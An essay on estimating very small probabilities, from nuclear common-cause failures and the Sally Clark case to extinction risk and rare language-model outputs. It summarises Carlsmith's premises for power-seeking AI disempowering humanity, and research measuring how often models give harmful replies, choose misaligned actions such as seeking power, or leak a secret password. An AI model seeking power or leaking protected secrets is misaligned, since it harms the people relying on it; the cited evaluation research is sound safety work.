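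Nuclear engineers try to measure common causes of failure. They group components that are likely to fail together. Such components tend to share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, according to a report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. According to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of these failures and has used it to update its estimates since the early 2000s.

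No such database exists for human extinction, but the arithmetic has the same form. Howes's *Defence from extinction and log-odds* describes a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg in which a disaster must start, then grow to a global scale, then kill the last survivors. The chance of extinction is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the stages before it, so halving any one halves the chance of extinction. But the stages can share causes. A world war could lead someone to release an engineered virus, and also close the laboratories that would have made a vaccine and the ports that would have supplied remote islands. Estimating each stage for a world at peace would therefore give a product that was much too low.

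### The Sally Clark case

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is the death of a baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. A large British study had estimated the rate at 1 in 8,543 births for families like Clark's, in which nobody smoked, someone earned a wage, and the mother was either at least 27 or having her first child. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 73 million.

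Squaring assumes that a child's risk of SIDS is the same whether or not a sibling has died of it. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, the statistician called this assumption "very extreme". Brothers share genes and a home, so if one dies of SIDS, it is more likely that both have some unknown risk factor. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) said that the figure had "no statistical basis" and that the error probably worked against the defendant.

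Dependence can arise even if no death affects any other. *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (Campbell, Hall and colleagues, 2008) modelled a population in which the risk ranged from 1 in 8,543 for families with none of the three known risk factors to 1 in 214 for families with all of them. It treated deaths within each group as independent. Yet across the whole population, a family that had lost one baby to SIDS had a risk of 1 in 679 for the next, about twice the average, because such families were more likely to have been at high risk from the start. Multiplying is therefore valid only after sorting families by every risk factor they share, and some of those factors are unknown.

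Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023) measured the dependence in *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, using records of 2.7 million Danish births. Among 2,384 siblings of babies who had died of SIDS, eight also died of it, about 4.3 times the expected rate. With so few deaths, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8.5. The mathematician Ray Hill had earlier estimated a higher ratio. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, he put it at 10 to 22, while his 2004 paper, which the Folbigg Inquiry in Australia cites, put it at 5 to 10.

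*How general is the natural frequency effect?* points out that a ratio of 4.3 would change one in 73 million to about one in 17 million. That is still tiny, so wrongly assuming independence can't be the figure's only flaw. The base rate was also uncertain. Dawid guessed that it might rest on as few as four deaths and could easily be three times too low. Squaring turns a threefold error into a ninefold one. He thought it hard to rule out a chance of one in a million or even higher.

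Some newspapers made the more serious mistake of reading the result as the chance that Clark was innocent. Statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability that a family will have two cot deaths with the probability that two deaths that have already happened were cot deaths. NIST's warning about primality tests concerns the same kind of confusion.

Dawid showed that the method was absurd by applying it to murder. In 1996 England and Wales had 649,489 births, and 14 of the babies were later classed as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a probability of one in 2.2 billion for a double murder, so the argument used to rule out cot death would rule out murder even more firmly.

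The correct method compares the probabilities of the competing explanations. Dawid imagined 150 million families like Clark's and supposed that double cot death occurs in one in 5 million and double murder in one in 15 million. That gives 30 families with double cot deaths and 10 with double murders. If a family is known only to have lost two babies, the chance of murder is 10 in 40, or 25%. If the medical findings were five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the odds of murder would rise from 1 to 3 to 5 to 3, a probability of 62.5%. Dawid invented these numbers to explain the method, but any realistic ones would also give a chance of innocence far above one in 73 million.

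The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, chiefly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that one of the boys might have died of an infection. The judges added that the statistics would probably have been enough to overturn the convictions. An American appeal court had dealt with similar evidence in 1968, in *California v. Collins*. Prosecutors had multiplied the frequencies of several traits to argue that only one couple in 12 million would match the robbers. According to *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications*, the court objected that the prosecutors had no data for the frequencies and no grounds for treating the traits as independent. Men with beards, for example, are more likely than others to have moustaches.

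### Cook's rule

The applied mathematician John D. Cook suggests, as a crude correction, treating a claimed chance of one in a trillion as one in a million at best. Few people have observed anything a trillion times, so such a figure usually comes from multiplying probabilities. The correction amounts to assuming that some overlooked common cause has a chance of at least one in a million.

This rule is good advice for the virus laboratory. With the common cause included, the probability for four layers is one in 100,000, which is worse than Cook's best case, rather than the apparent one in a trillion. The rule can mislead when applied to a primality test. Twenty rounds of Miller–Rabin let a given composite through with a probability of about one in a trillion, and allowing for a month of memory faults raises this by only about a third. The rule is more useful for judging a claim that the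 whole program works, since the chance of a bug may well exceed one in a million.

The rule is a useful warning about figures obtained by multiplying unproved assumptions, but it can't replace an estimate of the dependence. In the Clark case, the measured dependence changed the product about fourfold, not a millionfold. The words "at best" also matter, because the rule concerns failures. If someone claimed a scheme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the world, it would be perverse to conclude that the chance was one in a million.

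### Many cautious premises

Forecasters also multiply probabilities when they split a scenario into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
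| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems safely than to build ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering almost all of humanity | 40% |
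| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from 5% to 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

He also warned that the method might bias the answer. It's hard to imagine fully how one's views would change if the earlier premises came true. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. And the catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, for example if people built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He suggested adding a percentage point or two to account for such cases.

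As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the chance was 74% on prediction markets. Trump's early victories were evidence that Silver had misjudged him, so they should have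 raised the chances for the later stages too.

Yudkowsky also complains, much as Carlsmith warns, that people forget alternative routes to the outcome and prefer middling probabilities. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, all ten succeed about 60% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets about 11%. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that readers who know about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake, because 90% seems too confident to them even when it is right. Yudkowsky recommends never using the method.

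Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an "egregious" example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because they were much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, in which someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled this kind of reasoning as something the top forecasters "would use all the time".

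People who don't split a scenario into steps can make the opposite error. *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* cites three studies in which doctors or medical students judged a patient more likely to have both a typical and an unusual symptom than to have the unusual one alone. Having both can't be more likely, since everyone with both symptoms has the unusual one.

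The critics of the term are right that the multiplication is sound, because the rule for conditional probabilities is a theorem. Silver's forecast is also only one case, which Yudkowsky picked after it had started to go wrong, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Kaufman's reply doesn't remove the difficulty of conditioning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also improve the odds of revival. Few people can apply such an update to all the later steps in a long list.

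Ignoring dependence between the factors makes their product too low, whether the factors are safeguards failing or premises coming true. To avoid this, a forecaster can estimate the probability of the last premise as if they had just learned that all the earlier ones had come true, and can compare the product with a direct estimate of the outcome. The forecaster then has to add the probabilities of any other routes to the outcome.

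### Adding risks

Adding small probabilities is much less sensitive to dependence than multiplying them. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This limit, called the union bound, holds even when the events are dependent, because the sum counts every outcome in which at least one event happens and counts the overlaps more than once. The chance of at least one event also can't be lower than the chance of the most likely single event.

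Suppose three catastrophes each have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening this century. The chance of at least one ranges from 0.1%, if they always occur together, to 0.3%, if no two ever do. Wrongly assuming independence gives 0.2997%, which is at most about three times too high. The chance of all three ranges from zero to 0.1%. Assuming independence here gives one in a billion, which may be a million times too low.

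Howes gives the exact total risk of extinction from independent sources with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is close to their sum when every risk is small. Dividing a risk into parts that each look small enough to ignore does not reduce this total. The main weakness of adding is that it covers only the risks someone has thought to list.

### Risk over time

Yearly risks add up in the same way. If the years are independent, an extinction risk of p a year gives a risk of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years. A risk of 0.1% a year therefore comes to 9.5% over a century, close to the 10% found by adding. Over 1,000 years it comes to 63%, while adding gives 100%, which is far too high.

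Yearly risks are unlikely to be independent, since the same weapons and institutions last for decades. They can also change from year to year. In each row of the table, the risk in the first year is 0.1%.

| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Equally likely to be 0.2% every year or zero every year | 9.1% | 43% |
| A one-in-ten chance of being 1% every year, otherwise zero | 6.3% | 10% |
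| Starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% of its value each year | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The second and third rows describe correlated years. Someone who doesn't know whether the world is dangerous or safe may give 0.1% as an average over both possibilities, but the danger is concentrated in the dangerous worlds, where much of it is redundant because one disaster is enough. Correlation therefore makes a disaster more likely if every safeguard must fail, but less likely if a single bad year can cause it.

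This holds only if the average yearly risk stays the same. If humanity survived a nuclear war but was left more exposed to a pandemic, the average risk in later years would rise, and the total risk could be higher than if the years were independent.

In the last row, the total never reaches 5%, however long humanity lasts. In general, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks over all future years add up to a finite number. A constant risk adds up to infinity, however small it is. So does a risk that falls too slowly, such as 0.1% in the first year, half of 0.1% in the second, a third of 0.1% in the third and so on, although its total grows extremely slowly.

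*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, gives a reason to expect the risk to fall: a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, coordination and foresight to meet larger ones. It also notes that many experts expect the greatest risks to come from technologies that are still developing, which could make the yearly risk rise first. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and grew by 1% of its value each year, the total risk over a century would be about 16%.

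How long a reduction in risk lasts matters as much as its size. Howes notes that at a constant yearly risk p, humanity can expect to survive for 1/p years, so permanently halving the risk adds another 1/p years. That is two years if the risk was 50%, and 1,000 years if it was 0.1%. Eliminating the 0.1% risk for just one year adds only one year.

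## What can be inferred when the catastrophe has never happened

Adding up yearly risks requires an estimate of the risk in each year. Hospitals can estimate the risk of dose errors by counting past ones, but humanity has never gone extinct, and a newly written flight-control program has never crashed an aircraft. A record without accidents is still some evidence that the risk is not large, since a large risk would probably have caused an accident by now. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the length of the record.

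### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, and it has never happened. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

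Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a severe reaction, the chance of a reaction is at most about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With only a few trials, the exact equation works better. If the event doesn't happen in ten trials, the exact equation gives a limit of 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

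Like the cosmic-ray limits for colliders, 3/n is an upper limit, and the true chance may be zero. "95% confidence" means that if p were above this limit, a record with no events would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability also depends on what one believed about p before the trials. For example, someone who knows that the drug is a sugar pill should put the chance of a severe reaction far below 3 in 1,000.

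### Why testing can't prove software ultra-reliable

Engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or 342,000 years, to show that a system meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would accumulate only 60 million hours before retirement. If none of them suffered the failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the target.

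Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

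A popular shortcut is to fix each bug as it is found, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 bugs. But later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

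Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer with no prior opinion, they derive a simple formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If its test record is the only evidence, a program that has never failed has an even chance of running as long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next ten is about 1%. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion hours of testing without failure. Anyone who claims a million hours after testing for a thousand is relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

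That belief could come from other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini find each kind too weak. Suppose a company's methods have produced ten successful systems out of ten. With no prior knowledge of the methods' success rate, the chance that the next system also succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which is good but far short of 1 − 10⁻⁹. Running several separately written programs side by side reduces the risk of failure less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because an input that makes one program fail is often hard for the others too.

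The target still makes sense. By their reckoning, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many. Engineers may even have met it, but they can't demonstrate this before the aircraft enter service.

Faster computers have not solved the problem, although simulation now allows far longer tests, as Littlewood and Strigini note in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The main doubt becomes whether the simulated world is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct, which is again the problem of argument failure. Requirements had also tightened: the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in 10⁹ demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than its predecessor's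 twenty years earlier. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini still asks what regulators should make of expensive analyses that produce claims of tiny accident rates and "are so often wrong".

### Humanity's own record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat the human species as the system under test. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), the continuous version of (1 − p)ⁿ. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans lived about 200,000 years ago, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on μ of about one in 67,000 a year.

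The paper uses two other cut-offs. One rules out rates that would give a species less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, and the other rules out only rates that would give it less than a one-in-a-million chance.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly limit, one-in-ten cut-off | Yearly limit, one-in-a-million cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
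| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A limit of one in 87,000 a year is about 0.1% per century. It covers all natural hazards together, including unidentified ones, which a sum over listed hazards would miss.

The last row is less trustworthy than the first because *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both died out during those two million years. The record shows only that a lineage survived, not every species in it. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or one in 560,000 a year. That rate is well below the limits from 200,000 years but above the limit of one in 870,000 from two million years.

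The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the whole period. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about nuclear weapons, because they never faced any. The record for nuclear weapons begins in 1945, and 81 years without extinction give a limit of 3.6% a year. At that rate, humanity would have about one chance in forty of lasting a century. For a technology five years old, the limit is 45% a year. These limits are correct but too high to be useful, and any smaller figure has to come from other evidence.

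Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. One of their examples uses President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of human extinction in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, but the natural risk is so low that even a small man-made risk could exceed it.

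The same limits can test claims about risks that mix natural and human causes. For a natural disease to have more than a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the old risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold. Anyone who claims the chance is that high needs to explain how modern conditions raised it so much.

### Records that only survivors can read

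Unlike a software test, in which an engineer can watch the program fail, a survival record can never include the observers' own extinction. This creates an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

Suppose a giant asteroid hits half of 1,000 planets with early life. Life that suffers a hit has a one-in-ten chance of producing astronomers, and life that escapes always produces them. Astronomers appear on 500 planets that escaped and 50 that were hit. Only 50 of these 550 civilisations, about 9%, find a giant crater on their own planet, though half of the original planets were hit. If every hit were fatal, none would find one.

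In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that scientists systematically underestimate the frequency of any catastrophe that would have prevented observers from existing, because they base their risk estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars on how often such events have occurred. The effect is strongest for the deadliest events. Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier corrected the collider argument for a similar bias.

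Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that some past events are impossible to discover but denies that this biases the estimates the way survivorship bias would. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, takes the same side but calls the argument "extremely uncertain".

The imaginary planets show how both sides can be partly right. Suppose an astronomer finds no crater and compares two theories, that asteroids hit half of all planets or only a tenth. If a tenth are hit, 900 of the 1,000 planets escape and 10 of the rest recover, so 900 of 910 civilisations (99%) find no crater. If half are hit, the figure is 500 of 550 (91%). The shadow is the result that, among civilisations that exist, a clean record hardly favours either theory.

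But the astronomer also knows that their civilisation exists, which was less likely if hits are common. Out of 1,000 planets, 900 produce astronomers with a clean record under the first theory and 500 under the second. That ratio, 1.8 to 1, is the same as if the record were taken at face value, because the smaller number of civilisations under the second theory offsets the fact that every surviving astronomer sees no craters.

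The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Only someone who says they may not, because they could never have observed their own nonexistence, should correct the record of past catastrophes for this selection effect.

For natural extinction, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the correction is necessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that it is and calculated its size. In their simplest model, early humans become capable of science through one chance event, which can happen in any year. However unlikely that event is, the limit of one in 87,000 rises only to about one in 53,000, and the limit of one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached science would have reached it early and would look back on a short history. With a yearly risk of one in 1,000, that history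 would typically be about 1,000 years long, whereas humans look back on 200,000 years.

In their other models, the chance of reaching science rises over time, or science requires several steps in sequence. The bias becomes severe only if science was very unlikely to arrive early. In the extreme case, science always takes the same time to arrive, say 200,000 years. Every species able to ask how likely the catastrophe is must then have gone at least that long without one, so its clean record is no evidence that the risk is low.

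The authors find such a rigid timetable implausible. At a yearly risk of one in 10,000, a species would have about one chance in 485 million of lasting 200,000 years. (They give one in 200 million, which appears to be a slip.) They argue that anyone who accepts that humans were this lucky should also accept that science might have developed early, at similar odds. Archaeology gives their view some support, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The fates of other mammals provide a further check, because human existence depended much less on whether those species survived.

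### From small events to large ones

A record with no large disaster may still contain smaller ones of the same kind. Scientists can count the events of each size, find how quickly the frequency falls as the size grows, and extend the pattern to larger events. Asteroids are the best example. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km across, and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 km across.

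Many curves pass through those two points. If the curve is *thin-tailed*, each extra kilometre of diameter makes impacts rarer by a constant factor, here about 1.9. If it is *heavy-tailed*, each doubling of the diameter makes them rarer by a constant factor, here about 2.9. The table shows the average time between impacts under each assumption.

| Diameter at least | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
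| 1 km | 500,000 years | 500,000 years |
| 3 km | 1.7 million years | 2.7 million years |
| 5 km | 6 million years | 6 million years |
| 10 km | 134 million years | 17 million years |
| 20 km | 67 billion years | 51 million years |

A scientist would need a great many impacts to tell the curves apart at sizes up to 5 km. The curves differ by a factor of eight at 10 km and by a factor of 1,300 at 20 km. On the thin-tailed curve, a 20 km impact should not have happened even once in the history of the universe.

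Neither column is a forecast. Astronomers don't have to choose between them using only two data points, because they can count large asteroids through telescopes and date the craters of old impacts. The same physics also applies to small and large impacts. Estimates of asteroid frequency are therefore well grounded, but these advantages are missing for most other threats to humanity.

Knowing how often impacts occur does not establish how often they would cause extinction. Some researchers argue that a 1 km asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis occur about once in 15 million years. But rarer impacts can still account for most of the expected deaths. Impacts in the 5 km class are 12 times rarer than those in the 1 km class, so they contribute more to expected deaths if each would kill more than 12 times as many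 people.

Volcanoes are harder to assess. A 2004 estimate put eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 1.1 million years, and a 2018 estimate put them at one every 17,000 years. The newer rate is higher than the limit of one in 87,000 a year on natural extinction, so most such eruptions can't be fatal to the species. The largest eruption of the past two million years occurred about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

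Choosing a thin tail by habit can produce absurd results. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright repeat Nassim Taleb's example of financial models, which often assume that changes in share prices follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), whose tail is very thin. The Black Monday crash of 1987 was 20 standard deviations from the average. Under a normal distribution, a fall that large would be expected once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.

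Suppose instead that the bell curve holds up to two standard deviations, and that beyond this point a fall twice as large is eight times rarer. A fall the size of Black Monday's would then occur about once in 44,000 trading days, or 170 years. The two models would give similar predictions for most days.

Goodwin and Wright also warn that any collection of cases covers only the past and is likely to lack the rarest events. Extending a curve fitted to those cases can make up for the missing rare events if the same process produces events of every size, but it can't account for a new process. Even a complete count of natural epidemics, for example, doesn't measure the risk that someone will design a virus.

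### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face the same problem, but they can soon check their estimates. A developer might test a million prompts and see no dangerous reply. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, which would mean 3,000 dangerous replies a day at a billion prompts a day.

Testing even a single prompt takes many trials, because a model draws its replies at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several small models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 random replies to each.

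Sampling on that scale takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, drew replies from the altered version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted average estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful reply. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. But harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

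Wu and Hilton studied much rarer outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random text of a given kind to very small models and asked how often the model would rank one particular word-piece as the most likely to come next. To find the right answers, they ran 2³² (about 4 billion) random inputs. They then tested whether methods that use less computation could estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

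*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same benchmark and shows how the methods go wrong. Importance sampling that searches for triggering inputs often finds none for the rarest outputs and estimates their probability as exactly zero, although it is positive. Another method splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It never returns zero, but its estimates tend to be too high, most of all for the rarest outputs.

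The researchers' own method moves towards the rare output in stages and multiplies the conditional probability of each stage given the one before. Its estimates are centred closer to the true probability but vary more, and some are far too low. The researchers found that several of these were too low because the distribution they had assumed for the model's internal activity had the wrong tail. The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method that tends to overestimate often scored best.

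Staged sampling also works on large commercial models without access to their internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies, with as few as 200 queries. The probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, which the researchers build from the vocabulary of a second model, and they change with the choice of that model. The researchers present the results as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

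Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead, much as one might with asteroids. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of a few hundred test queries, measure p, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This is usually tiny but rarely zero.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values.
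3. Take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻³. On this scale, a straight line through these points halves the exponent with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Extending the line gives one query in 10,000 a p of at least 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, and one in 100,000 a p of at least 18%. The test queries would almost never produce the behaviour, but a large deployment would contain queries that produce it regularly.

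To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict results for up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 for some measures. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

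| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, some of the rest must have been off by far more than that. The straight line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time. The thin-tail problem again explains the bell curve's poor results, because most of the scores it is fitted to come from ordinary queries.

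Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast depends on two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the test data. If the tail is heavier, the forecast is too low, and if it is lighter, the forecast is too high. The second is that the test set contains the kinds of query that will score highest in use. This assumption matters more, because fitting the line carefully cannot make up for a missing kind of query. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred.

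Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but a small test set can still miss a kind of query that is rare there. Their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

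Their remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. The training needed a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one version without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The training also requires a large sample of the prompts the model will receive in use, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt that nobody has thought to include.

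## How well people judge probabilities below one percent

A developer can estimate how often a language model gives dangerous replies by sampling a million replies and counting the dangerous ones. Forecasters can't sample the coming century this way, so they have to use their own judgement to estimate the chance of human extinction. Boaz Barak argues that people can't judge very small probabilities. He was criticising Bostrom's calculation of the value of a minute reduction in existential risk, but his argument applies to any tiny probability of a distant event.

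### Barak's argument

Barak thinks people can estimate the probability of events decades away to the nearest power of ten at best. If what one expert ate for breakfast can change the average estimate of 1,000 experts by 10⁻⁵, a probability smaller than that is uninformative. He would have forecasters use phrases such as "possible" or "can't be ruled out" instead.

Barak adds that "we cannot improve what we cannot measure". If a catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody can see whether its probability was 1% or 0.1%, so people trying to lower it can't tell whether they are succeeding. He thinks they need a proxy, a measurable quantity that roughly follows the risk, such as the number of nuclear warheads.

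The breakfast example understates the noise. If all 1,000 experts shift their estimates by one percentage point, each up or down at random, the average typically moves by about 0.03 percentage points, or 3 in 10,000. A survey that noisy can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from zero. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' forecasts seem to have a very heavy tail. If so, averaging more forecasts may not produce a stable answer. The median, the middle answer when all are in order, is much steadier because a small change in one expert's estimate hardly ever moves it.

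Barak borrows the rule about significant digits from physics, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his. Significant digits reflect a measurement's relative precision, so they don't limit how small the measurement can be. For example, 0.000003 has only one significant digit, and a physicist can report it if the instrument is sensitive enough. What an expert ate for breakfast might change an estimate from 3% to 4%, but it would not make an astronomer raise the estimated yearly chance of a large asteroid impact from one in a billion to 1%.

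Barak's conclusion therefore depends on what kind of errors people make. If they are typically wrong by a factor of ten, an estimate of one in a million is still strong evidence against a risk of one in a hundred. But if they are typically wrong by a percentage point, whatever the size of the risk, any estimate below 1% is mostly noise.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

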